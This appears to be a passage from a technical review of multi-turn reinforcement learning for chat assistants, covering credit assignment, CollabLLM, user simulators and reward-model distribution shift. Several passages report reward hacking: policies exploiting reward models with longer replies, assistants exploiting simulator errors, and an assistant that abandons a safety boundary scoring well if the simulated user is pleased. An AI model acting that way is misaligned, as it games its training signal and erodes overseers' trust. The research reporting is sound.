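GRPO had the same information, so its lower scores are due to not separating the replies. Larger models also benefited from MICA. Qwen3 32B scored 84.2 after MICA and 73.6 after GRPO. The evidence on short-sightedness is less clear. Training on total rewards gave a higher score than training on immediate rewards for one model and a lower score for the other, so ignoring later effects did not consistently lower the score.

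The weighting of immediate rewards and totals may have changed how the model behaved. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues varied the weights for Qwen2.5 7B, conversations averaged 26.9 exchanges with immediate rewards only and 32.3 with totals only. They interpret the shorter conversations as a sign that the model short-sightedly takes quick gains and ends the conversation too early. But a longer conversation is not necessarily better. The model passed an average of 8.0 cases with immediate rewards only, 9.0 with equal weights and 8.4 with totals only. Across five runs for each setting, the clearer difference was that results varied much more with immediate rewards only.

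Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, keep the final score and use the rewards after each reply only to divide the credit. Their simulated user has a level of negative emotion and a level of trust, both from 0 to 100, and updates them after every reply. The final levels determine the score for the conversation. For each reply, the program calculates

$$A_\tau = A^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,(r_\tau - \bar r)$$

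where $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is the GRPO advantage from the final score, $r_\tau$ is the immediate improvement after reply $\tau$, and $\bar r$ is the average improvement in that conversation. The weight $\alpha$ is 15, because the improvements are small numbers.

Suppose a conversation has an outcome advantage of 1.0, and its three replies have immediate rewards of 0.06, −0.02 and 0.02. The average reward is 0.02, so the replies get advantages of 1.6, 0.4 and 1.0, which still average 1.0. The second reply upset the user, but the update makes it slightly more likely because the conversation ended well. If the outcome advantage were 0.3, the same reply would get an advantage of −0.3 and become less likely.

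This method raised the score of Qwen3 8B from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means that the user ended in the same state as at the start. Without the rewards for individual replies, training reached only −4.9. Without subtracting the average, it reached +10.0. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the average, which, if left in, acts as a second reward for the whole conversation and interferes with the final score. Part of the improvement came from setting a minimum for the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, which keeps nearly equal scores from causing large updates. Without this minimum, the score fell to +14.4.

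The model trained with one simulated user also improved with another, from −23.7 to +16.6. But both users were language models, and training conversations lasted at most eight exchanges, which leaves little time for an early reply to have a delayed effect.

### When a reward for each reply is short-sighted

Rewarding individual replies solves part of the credit problem, but assumes that something measurable after each reply indicates progress. The DeepMind agents relied on people to recognise progress in a recording. MICA relies on a judge's estimate of three emotional needs, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such frequent feedback is hard to get outside a simulation. They replaced the judge with two other language models during training, and scores changed by at most 2.7 points. But all three judges used the same definition of the user's needs, so the test does not show whether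 that definition fits real people.

The method in *EIBench* can bring back some short-sightedness. Suppose a question slightly annoys the user but makes a much better letter possible. The final score credits the conversation, but the correction moves credit from the question to the letter, because the user's mood improves only when the letter arrives. If the weight on the correction is large enough, the question may become less likely even in successful conversations. Performance fell when Zhu and colleagues raised the weight from 15 to 20, though they did not check whether this was the reason.

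One group of their scenarios should be sensitive to this problem. In these, the user pressures the assistant to cross a boundary, and a refusal may annoy the user before the assistant can calm them down. All 15 models in their main comparison scored below zero on these scenarios. Rewards for individual replies still raised the trained model's score on them from −16.0 to +0.2. But the score depends only on the user's emotion and trust, not on whether the assistant kept to its boundary, so an assistant that gave in could score well if the simulated user was pleased.

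A better measure of progress would be the expected final result. In the earlier landlord example, rewarding each reply for the change in the expected result would give the question +0.25 as soon as the assistant asks it, because the expected result includes the value of the answer. Rewarding each reply for the change in the user's mood might give the question −0.1.

An accurate value function would provide this forecast. Human raters could too, if they were good at predicting how a conversation would end. But a model can learn to make the forecast only from conversations with known outcomes. Errors in the forecast would give some replies too much credit and others too little, and reducing those errors takes more finished conversations with reliable ratings.

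## Training against simulated users

Collecting complete conversations from people is expensive, so researchers often train the assistant with a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user, as in REFUEL and MICA. The assistant learns to do well with the simulator, which helps real users only if the simulator behaves like them.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated conversations to score a reply by the conversation that follows it. Suppose a simulated user wants to end a lease but has typed only "Write a letter to my landlord." The assistant writes a candidate reply, such as a question about the letter's purpose. The program then continues the conversation several times, with the simulator playing the user and the assistant writing the later replies. It scores each whole conversation, and the average becomes the candidate's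 score. It scores other candidates, such as a letter requesting repairs, in the same way, and training then makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

Wu and colleagues call this average the *multiturn-aware reward*:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ is the candidate reply, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is the rest of the conversation. The distribution of continuations, $P$, depends on both the simulator and the assistant. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. The result is the reply's Q-value, which the program estimates by simulation. It can serve as the reward for a single reply, so PPO and DPO can use it without modification.

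The score for a conversation $t$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(t,g) - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big) + J(t)$$

$S$ measures task success by comparing the final document, code or answer with a reference solution. The middle term penalizes the tokens the user has to read and write. $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so a 400-token conversation had a penalty of 0.2, and the penalty stopped rising at 2,000 tokens.

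Suppose that after the clarifying question, the continuations average 0.8 for task success, −0.2 for tokens and 0.8 for interactivity, a total of 1.4. After the repairs letter, the user has to explain the mistake, and the averages are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. The question gets the higher reward although it contains no letter. But interactivity accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9 difference, so a judge that scores questions too generously could make the assistant ask too many. With a simulated user who wanted repairs, the letter might well get the higher reward. Over many users with different goals, training favours whichever reply gets the higher reward on average.

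Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so CollabLLM simulates only a few turns ahead. In training, Wu and colleagues used three continuations of up to two further turns, or up to six simulated exchanges for each candidate. REFUEL, an earlier method, also branches from a shared history, so Wu and colleagues are unfair to include it among the earlier methods they describe as learning only from correlations in finished conversations. REFUEL compares one continuation of each reply, whereas CollabLLM averages several, which makes each estimate less noisy but takes more computation.

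### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues created three tasks in which GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. In the first, the user wants a document like one of 100 articles from Medium, a blogging site. BLEU measures success by counting the word sequences that the result shares with the original. The second task uses 600 programming problems and measures the share of solutions that pass a set of tests. The third uses 200 difficult mathematics problems, and a language model judges whether the final answer is correct.

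The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines included the untrained model and the same model with instructions to ask questions. Wu and colleagues trained two versions, by supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO, on conversations generated in advance with GPT-4o as the assistant. They then trained those two versions further with PPO and online DPO, using simulations of the model's own replies.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask | Fine-tuned | PPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
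|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Documents: thousands of tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: % passing tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Code: thousands of tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
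| Mathematics: % correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics: thousands of tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. The first figure averages online DPO's relative gains over the instructed model, which were 5% for documents, 18% for code and 32% for mathematics. It therefore combines scores from a word-matching formula (BLEU), program tests and a language model's verdicts. The absolute gains were 1.8 BLEU points for documents, 2 percentage points for code and 4 percentage points for mathematics. If the mathematics test used all 200 problems, 4 points is eight more correct answers.

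The interactivity gain is larger but less informative. The judge was instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all relevant questions, and training had directly rewarded a judge's score for interactivity. The 46.3% figure also uses the untrained model as the baseline for mathematics, where it scored lower than the instructed model. Using the instructed model throughout would give about 44%. Some of the improvement in all these gains may also come from GPT-4o, which wrote the assistant's turns in the first stage of training.

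Wu and colleagues tested the look-ahead more directly by comparing rewards on the document task. They trained with windows of one, two and three future turns, and with three immediate rewards: a judge's rating of helpfulness, the task score alone, and the full formula with no future turns. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than any of the immediate rewards. Longer windows generally did better, but Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance performance against cost.

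A programming example shows why the rewards differ. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user did not want, and another asked about the requirements. The helpfulness rating was higher for the code. The task score was zero for both, because the code was wrong and the question contained none. The full formula scored the question slightly higher even without looking ahead, and much higher with two or three future turns included.

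Training on the programming task also made the model ask more questions elsewhere. In a test of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. The model became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked many more needless questions.

### People using CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the untrained model, the instructed model or CollabLLM, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed one. Those who used CollabLLM rated their documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in 56.9% of cases, against 39.3% with the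 untrained model.

People's opinions of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while their opinions of the other two assistants rose. Some people praised CollabLLM for raising points they had not considered, but one complained that it asked for information they had already given.

These results from real users are encouraging, but people judged their own documents. The experiment with prepared recommendations showed that people can feel more satisfied after answering questions even when the advice is no better. Everyone also had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study provides little evidence about whether CollabLLM helps people finish in fewer. And CollabLLM was trained on examples from GPT-4o as well as with its rewards, while the untrained model had neither, so the study can't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

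### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this kind of training transfers to people. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulators, keeping the algorithm (GRPO), the two judging models and the scoring rubric the same. The judging models were given the user's goal and scored each complete conversation, which lasted up to five exchanges.

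All the simulators in the main experiment came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The simplest role-played the user throughout, following instructions adapted from CollabLLM. The second started from a real user's opening message and role-played the rest. The third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 270,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT models. It learned to predict what the person typed next and when they ended the conversation.

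The researchers evaluated the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held back from WildChat. An assistant writes the next reply, and language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The researchers also recruited 283 people for writing tasks. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued the conversation from it.

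| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench wins against untrained assistant | People's choices against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-played throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| The same, with random personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fitted to real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

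People showed no clear preference between the assistant trained against the fully role-played user and the one with no such training. The role-play-trained assistant won 50.6% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained against the fitted simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the role-play-trained one (53.4% to 61.1%). Participants often called the simulator-trained assistant's replies more personal and natural, though some found them too long. They described the role-play-trained assistant as thorough but often stiff and heavy on bullet points.

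The experiment by Suh and colleagues shows that a rise in reward with a role-played user is poor evidence that people will prefer the result. It does not refute the CollabLLM study, because the methods differed. Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges for their rewards, while Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, trained it first on GPT-4o's conversations, and compared its final work with reference solutions.

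It is also a limited test of foresight. The participants compared single replies, as raters do in ordinary RLHF, so they could undervalue a useful question. WildBench has the same limitation because it scores one reply to a fixed history. Neither test measures whether training on simulated conversations improves whole conversations.

### Why gains with role-played users fail to transfer

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift. Role-played users are cooperative, write well-organised messages and respond predictably, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained with role-played users sees only a narrow range of conversations and can learn habits that work only in those. If the assistant asks what the landlord letter is for, a role-played user might reliably give the purpose, the dates and the landlord's name, while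 a real person might type "the boiler again" and expect the assistant to work out the rest.

To check this explanation, the researchers tested each assistant with simulators not used in its training. With the fully role-played user, the judges' average score rose from 68.5 out of 100 for the untrained assistant to 88.5 after training with that user. With the fitted simulator, the same training raised the score only from 60.9 to 72.9. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5 there, and it also did best with every role-played user. With a second fitted simulator, based on conversations from another period and mostly with newer models, it scored 82.8, compared with 73.0 for the assistant trained with the fully role-played user.

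Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to one trained with role-played users who started from real opening messages. In tests with the fitted simulator, both scored lower in longer conversations, but the second assistant's scores fell more steeply. In tests with role-played users, the gap between the assistants stayed roughly constant, so a developer who tested only with those users would not have seen it widen.

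An unrealistic simulator may not be the whole explanation. With the fitted simulator, the role-play-trained assistant still scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people had no clear preference between them. Either the fitted simulator also differs from people in ways that matter, or the judges gave credit for qualities that people cared less about. The people in the study also did only writing tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

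Studies of other simulators have found similar gaps. In customer-service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the start and put up with the agents' errors. Training gives an assistant little incentive to ask questions if users tell it everything unprompted. Instructions to the simulator can reduce this problem, and CollabLLM told its simulator to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. But *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and still found a large gap. The simulators missed some common behaviours and produced others that real users did not show.

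### Personas and larger simulators

A small amount of real data seems to have helped more than giving role-played users varied personas to make them less uniform. On WildBench, the assistant trained with real opening messages won 55.2% of comparisons against the one trained with full role-play. The assistant trained with personas won only 51.0% against the one trained with real opening messages alone, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers did not test either version with people.

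Larger role-playing models did not help much either. Suh and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters as the simulator. The resulting assistants won 48.2% and 52.3% of comparisons against the one trained with the original simulator, neither significantly different from 50%. The researchers suggest that a more capable model writes more fluent messages without becoming more like a typical user.

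Larger simulators produced better assistants once the simulators had been trained on real users' messages. The trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 67.9% with a fitted simulator of 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. The larger fitted simulators also better predicted the messages of real users whose conversations they had not seen, which is consistent with the explanation that greater realism caused the improvement.

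The simulator mattered most for open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the WildBench requirements for creative writing than the one trained with the fully role-played user, and 10.2 points more for editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and programming, probably because those tasks depend more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. A landlord letter is closer to creative writing and editing, where developers have no answer key and most need a realistic user.

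### Rewarding the question instead of the outcome

Other methods use simulated conversations but avoid estimating how each reply affects the final result. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle bookings for hotels, restaurants and trains. One part of the reward is for following a required format, in which the model reasons before it asks a question. The other part is for the quality of the question, which a language model judges by whether it is relevant, specific and likely to advance the task. The reward does not depend on whether the booking succeeds.

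Task success with a simulated user nevertheless rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The reinforcement learning may not have been essential. A model trained with DPO on pairs of conversations, in which the better one included a clarifying question and the worse one left it out, reached 45.7%, within the margin of error of the reinforcement learning result. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not penalise needless questions and that people might find the resulting assistant tiresome. They also did not test it with human users.

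Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, reward a question for the information it brings out. They took professional writing tasks and hid the recommended procedure and the required format from the assistant, but showed both to a simulated user. The assistant could ask up to five questions. Each earned 1 if the user's answer drew on any hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation. Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% for the same model before training. Human annotators also preferred the trained model's questions and the resulting outlines.

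This reward gives quicker feedback than a score for the finished document, but it counts a trivial detail as much as a crucial one. It also assumes that the user already knows everything the document should contain and only has to be asked. Someone writing to a landlord may not know that the letter should include a deadline, so a question about deadlines would get no useful answer.

### Learning from conversations collected in advance

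CollabLLM's online versions need new simulations as the policy changes. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, avoid this cost by training on a fixed set of scored conversations. Their first method, Refit, is ordinary fine-tuning in which each conversation counts in proportion to its reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\Big[r(\tau)\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \tau_{<t})\Big]$$

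where $\tau$ is a conversation produced by an earlier policy $\pi_0$, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply at step $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is the conversation before that reply. Apart from a constant, this quantity is never greater than the policy's true expected reward, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum. The guarantee is tight when the policy matches the one that produced the data and becomes weaker as the two move apart.

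The second method, Swift, standardises the rewards of conversations about the same task. If two landlord conversations score 0.9 and 0.6, Refit weights their replies by 0.9 and 0.6, which makes the replies in both more likely. Swift uses weights of about +0.71 and −0.71, so it makes the replies in the worse conversation less likely. Both methods give every reply in a conversation the same weight, so they still have the credit assignment problem.

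Mukherjee and colleagues tested the methods on three-step conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. When the simulated teacher prompted the model to think again, Swift had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. The results were weaker when the model asked clarifying questions. Accuracy rose from 10% to 28% with Refit and 24% with Swift on one set of science questions, and from 6% to 24% with Refit and 26% with Swift on another, with standard errors of about 6 points. But Swift had reached 68% and 92% on the same two sources when the model reasoned without asking questions. Exam questions usually contain all the necessary information, so the model had little to gain by asking.

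Training was meant to raise the GPT-4o judge's overall score, but the score fell in both tests of clarifying questions, even though accuracy improved. The researchers had no human evaluation to settle which measure better reflected conversation quality. A fixed data set also can't show how a user would respond to a question that the earlier policy never asked.

### Stand-ins for the user and the rater

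A simulated conversation usually uses two learned models in place of people, one to write the user's messages and another to judge the result. Better data for the user simulator does not correct errors in the judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) combines the two roles by training a simulator both to write the user's messages and to evaluate each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Its scores could be closer to a user's own opinion than an outside judge's, but errors in how it represents the user could distort both the conversation and the reward.

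Even a simulator trained on real users' messages becomes less reliable as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which seldom asked clarifying questions, so the data probably included few examples of people answering such questions, ignoring them or giving up. If training makes the assistant ask more often, it will increasingly depend on simulated replies in situations where the simulator had little data. The assistant could also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as it can exploit those of a reward model.

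Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations from points within real conversations and continuing them for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. They acknowledge that this also shortens the horizon, so the assistant may not learn strategies that take longer to work. Another option is to release the improved assistant, collect new conversations and retrain the simulator on them. This would capture how people respond to the assistant's new behaviour, but it brings back some of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

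When a user wants a letter asking a landlord for repairs, a short simulation is long enough to credit the assistant's question for the letter that follows. A limit of five exchanges would cover 91% of the conversations in WildChat. But the simulation stops when the user has the letter, before the landlord has read it, so it can't show whether the repairs were done. It also can't show whether, after several weeks, the user has learned to write such letters or come to depend on the assistant for them. To reward those effects, a simulator would have to predict what people do between conversations, and researchers train simulators on chat messages, which contain little evidence about that.

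## Reward-model errors on unfamiliar prompts, long conversations and different raters

The reward model that scores a simulated conversation has learned from a limited set of ratings. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those ratings and the material on which developers later use the model. Even before reinforcement learning begins, prompts may concern topics or languages that hardly appear in the ratings, conversations may be longer than the ones raters read, and users' preferences may differ from the raters'. Training then adds to the shift by changing the policy's replies. Baldo and colleagues found that their reward model was still easy to exploit when training covered several turns with a simulated user.

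### Why an unfamiliar reply still gets a definite score

A reward model turns the conversation and the reply into a long list of numbers, which its last layer combines into one score. It can do this for any text, including text unlike anything in the ratings. Training corrects the model only for wrong predictions on rated pairs, so nothing in training moves the scores of two unfamiliar replies closer together.

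Suppose raters compared only letters written in English, and the reward model then scores two letters written in Welsh at 3.0 and 1.0. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a prediction that 88% of raters would choose the first letter. The same scores would give the same percentage if the model had been trained on thousands of comparisons of Welsh letters, so the percentage doesn't show how much data supports it.

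### How an average can hide the error

Developers usually test a reward model on ratings held back from its training data. Suppose it picks the reply people prefer in 77% of pairs with familiar prompts, but only 50% of pairs with unfamiliar ones, which is no better than chance. If 5% of the test prompts are unfamiliar, its test accuracy is 0.95 × 77 + 0.05 × 50, or 75.7%. If 40% of the prompts in real use are unfamiliar, its accuracy there is only 66.2%.

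On a test of 1,000 pairs, the complete failure on unfamiliar prompts lowers average accuracy by 1.35 points, which is about one standard error. A developer who looked only at the average could not distinguish this drop from chance variation. Reporting accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs separately helps, but with only 50 of them, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 unfamiliar pairs, so developers have to collect them deliberately.

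*From Approximation to Emergence* warns, without giving a measurement, that a reward model can be highly accurate on held-back ratings and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. Measured drops in accuracy vary a lot. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several experiments. In one, by Levine and colleagues, a reward model was right 72.3% of the time on familiar material and 70.3% after the researchers translated the prompts into other languages. Replacing some words in the replies with random ones lowered accuracy further, to 65.7%. In another, a model that had learned to score steps in mathematical solutions also worked fairly well in physics and chemistry, but much less well in psychology and history.

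On unfamiliar prompts, a reward model sometimes does better than guessing, but it can also do worse. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model, was right on only 46.6% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content without being swayed by style. Errors that follow style keep pushing the policy in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel over many updates as random errors do.

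### Familiar prompts, larger models and broader data

The simplest remedy is to train the policy only on prompts like those in the ratings. NVIDIA did this for a family of reasoning models (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). It trained the reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. When reinforcement learning included prompts from outside those data, training often became unstable or collapsed, which Wang and colleagues attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards. They therefore drew the prompts from the preference data.

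They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because programs can check those answers more reliably. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts had lowered scores by about 2% on AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition for school students. The effect is small, and unfamiliarity may not be the cause. The preference data included questions on science and code, so the reward model may instead have been poor at recognising correct mathematics.

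Training only on prompts familiar to the reward model avoids inaccurate scores, but users will still send the assistant other prompts after release. Its behaviour on those depends on how well it generalises from the familiar ones. In mathematics, developers can train on the excluded prompts by using a program to check the answers, but for a landlord letter in Welsh they need ratings from people who read Welsh.

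Larger reward models seem more reliable. Wang and colleagues trained four, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and compared them on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two replies. Accuracy rose from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest. The difference mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer replies, but reply length was much more stable with the largest. The largest also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25.

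Training with small reward models also needed extra safeguards. With the smallest one and a KL penalty, the policy peaked at step 350, before training collapsed. Wang and colleagues then changed how they averaged the loss over replies, so that long replies no longer counted for more, and kept the rewards between −1 and 1. With these changes, the policy peaked at step 950. With the largest reward model, training was stable without any of these measures.

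Wang and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more resilient to unfamiliar replies from the policy. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from the results of training, not from the reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar material. Using larger reward models also takes a lot of compute, since their largest had nine times as many parameters as the smaller of the two assistants they trained with it.

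Broader rating data should help too, but Liu and colleagues point out that it mostly helps with the shifts that developers anticipated when they collected it. They credit WorldPM, a model trained on 15 million preferences, with better generalisation across tasks. Wang and colleagues tried WorldPM as a starting point for their own reward model. The WorldPM-based model was ahead early in training, but an ordinary model of the same size caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 95.2% against 94.1%. WorldPM could still have an advantage on unusual prompts, which a standard test might not show.

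### Longer conversations

A reward model scoring the 20th reply in a conversation about a landlord dispute may have to connect that reply to a lease date in the second message. Tests of short exchanges reveal little about this ability, so *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a set of 1,900 examples with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Tang and colleagues took questions with known answers from existing collections of long documents, covering tasks such as summarising, citing sources and debugging code. Language models wrote several answers to each question, and an automatic measure, such as overlap with a reference summary, determined which was better. The researchers also created worse answers on purpose, for example by removing relevant passages from the document or adding thousands of irrelevant tokens before the model answered. The reward model has to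 choose between two answers or rank up to four. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which it chose correctly.

| Context length in tokens | Con-J-Qwen2-7B | Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after long-context training | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 65.4 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 74.9 | 61.4 | 57.9 |
| 8k | 55.0 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 49.0 |
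| 16k | 27.4 | 54.8 | 60.5 | 44.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| 32k | 16.8 | 48.2 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 64.2 | 56.5 |
| 64k | 19.0 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 45.7 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| 128k | 0.8 | 73.9 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 |

These models all give a verdict with an explanation, and the lowest scores are a poor measure of their judgement. Guessing would score 50%, so Con-J's score of 0.8% must mean that it mostly failed to give a usable verdict. Con-J was built for at most 32,000 tokens, and Tang and colleagues found that long inputs often made models ignore the required format. Some explanations also contradicted the accompanying verdict.

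Tang and colleagues report that accuracy falls below 50% once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, but they base this on a preliminary test of two kinds of task, and the fuller results show no such general rule. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each most accurate at the greatest length. The longest pairs may be easier, though, because the mix of tasks also changes with length. The safety examples, for instance, stop at 16,000 tokens.

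Reward models that output only a number cannot make formatting errors, and their accuracy was higher to begin with. Averaged over all context lengths, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 59% to 83% of pairs, depending on the task. This result is more relevant to ordinary RLHF, and it suggests that long contexts make scores less reliable but not worthless.

The proposed fix creates training examples whose correct verdict is known even when the context is very long. A program first finds the passages that matter for judging an answer, and a strong model judges the answer from those passages alone. The program then puts the irrelevant passages back, and the reward model learns to reach the same verdict from the full text. In a second stage, several models score each answer separately, and a vote decides the verdict. A variant of DPO then trains the reward model to prefer explanations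 that agree with that verdict.

For Con-J, this raised average accuracy across the lengths from 30.7% to 58.4% and left its RewardBench score almost unchanged. Another model, Qwen3-8B, gained about as much on long contexts but lost 3.4 points on RewardBench. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give a verdict in the right form. The two models that Tang and colleagues trained to output a number improved by only 2 to 3 points overall, and both got worse on the safety pairs.

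Long-RewardBench also tests long documents rather than long conversations. In a conversation, the user may change their mind, and the quality of one reply may depend on promises made in another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that reward models learn little about this from common preference data, because most pairs contain only one turn or differ only in the last reply. A model trained on such pairs gets almost no examples of an assistant contradicting itself partway through a conversation.

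Their method has a language model continue the beginning of an existing conversation twice, playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, the program alters the user's message before the assistant reads it, so that the reply doesn't quite fit what the user asked. It then restores the original message before the next turn, and does this for up to five turns. This produces two conversations that differ in quality throughout, without a human rating.

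Li and colleagues added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones. They then used the reward model to choose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the extra training conversations, so the reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The training examples were at most 2,048 tokens long, so conversations of dozens of turns remain untested.

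### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers could rely on a reward model more safely if its output also indicated when it had little evidence. The Bradley–Terry probability does not indicate this, because a prediction near 50% may mean either that raters were evenly divided over many similar pairs or that the training data contained no similar pairs.

A common idea is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Xu and colleagues point out that disagreement about the difference between two scores would be a reliable sign of uncertainty, but disagreement between the raw scores is not, because only the difference determines the predicted choice. If one model scores two letters at 3.4 and 3.0, and another scores them at −1.6 and −2.0, both predict the same choice because the difference is 0.4 in each case.

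Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model that reads both replies at once and predicts the difference directly. It divides that prediction by a measure of how far the pair lies from its training data:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{u}\right),\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $g$ is the predicted difference, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\phi$ is a list of features that the network computes from the prompt and the two replies. The program calculates the matrix $\Sigma$ from the training pairs. It is small for combinations of features that are common in those pairs and large for rare ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A predicted difference of 2 gives a probability of 88% for a familiar pair, where $u$ is close to 1, but 62% for an unfamiliar pair with a $u$ of 4.

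When $u$ exceeds a threshold, the program passes the pair to a stronger language model, which reasons about the two replies before choosing. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was right on 78.9% of the hard RM-Bench pairs. Such a judge is too slow to score every reply during training, so the method's value depends on which pairs it sends. Xu and colleagues found that $u$ was higher on two outside tests than on the data set that supplied the training pairs, and that accuracy fell as $u$ rose. For the same number of calls to the judge, sending uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending random ones and led to better policies.

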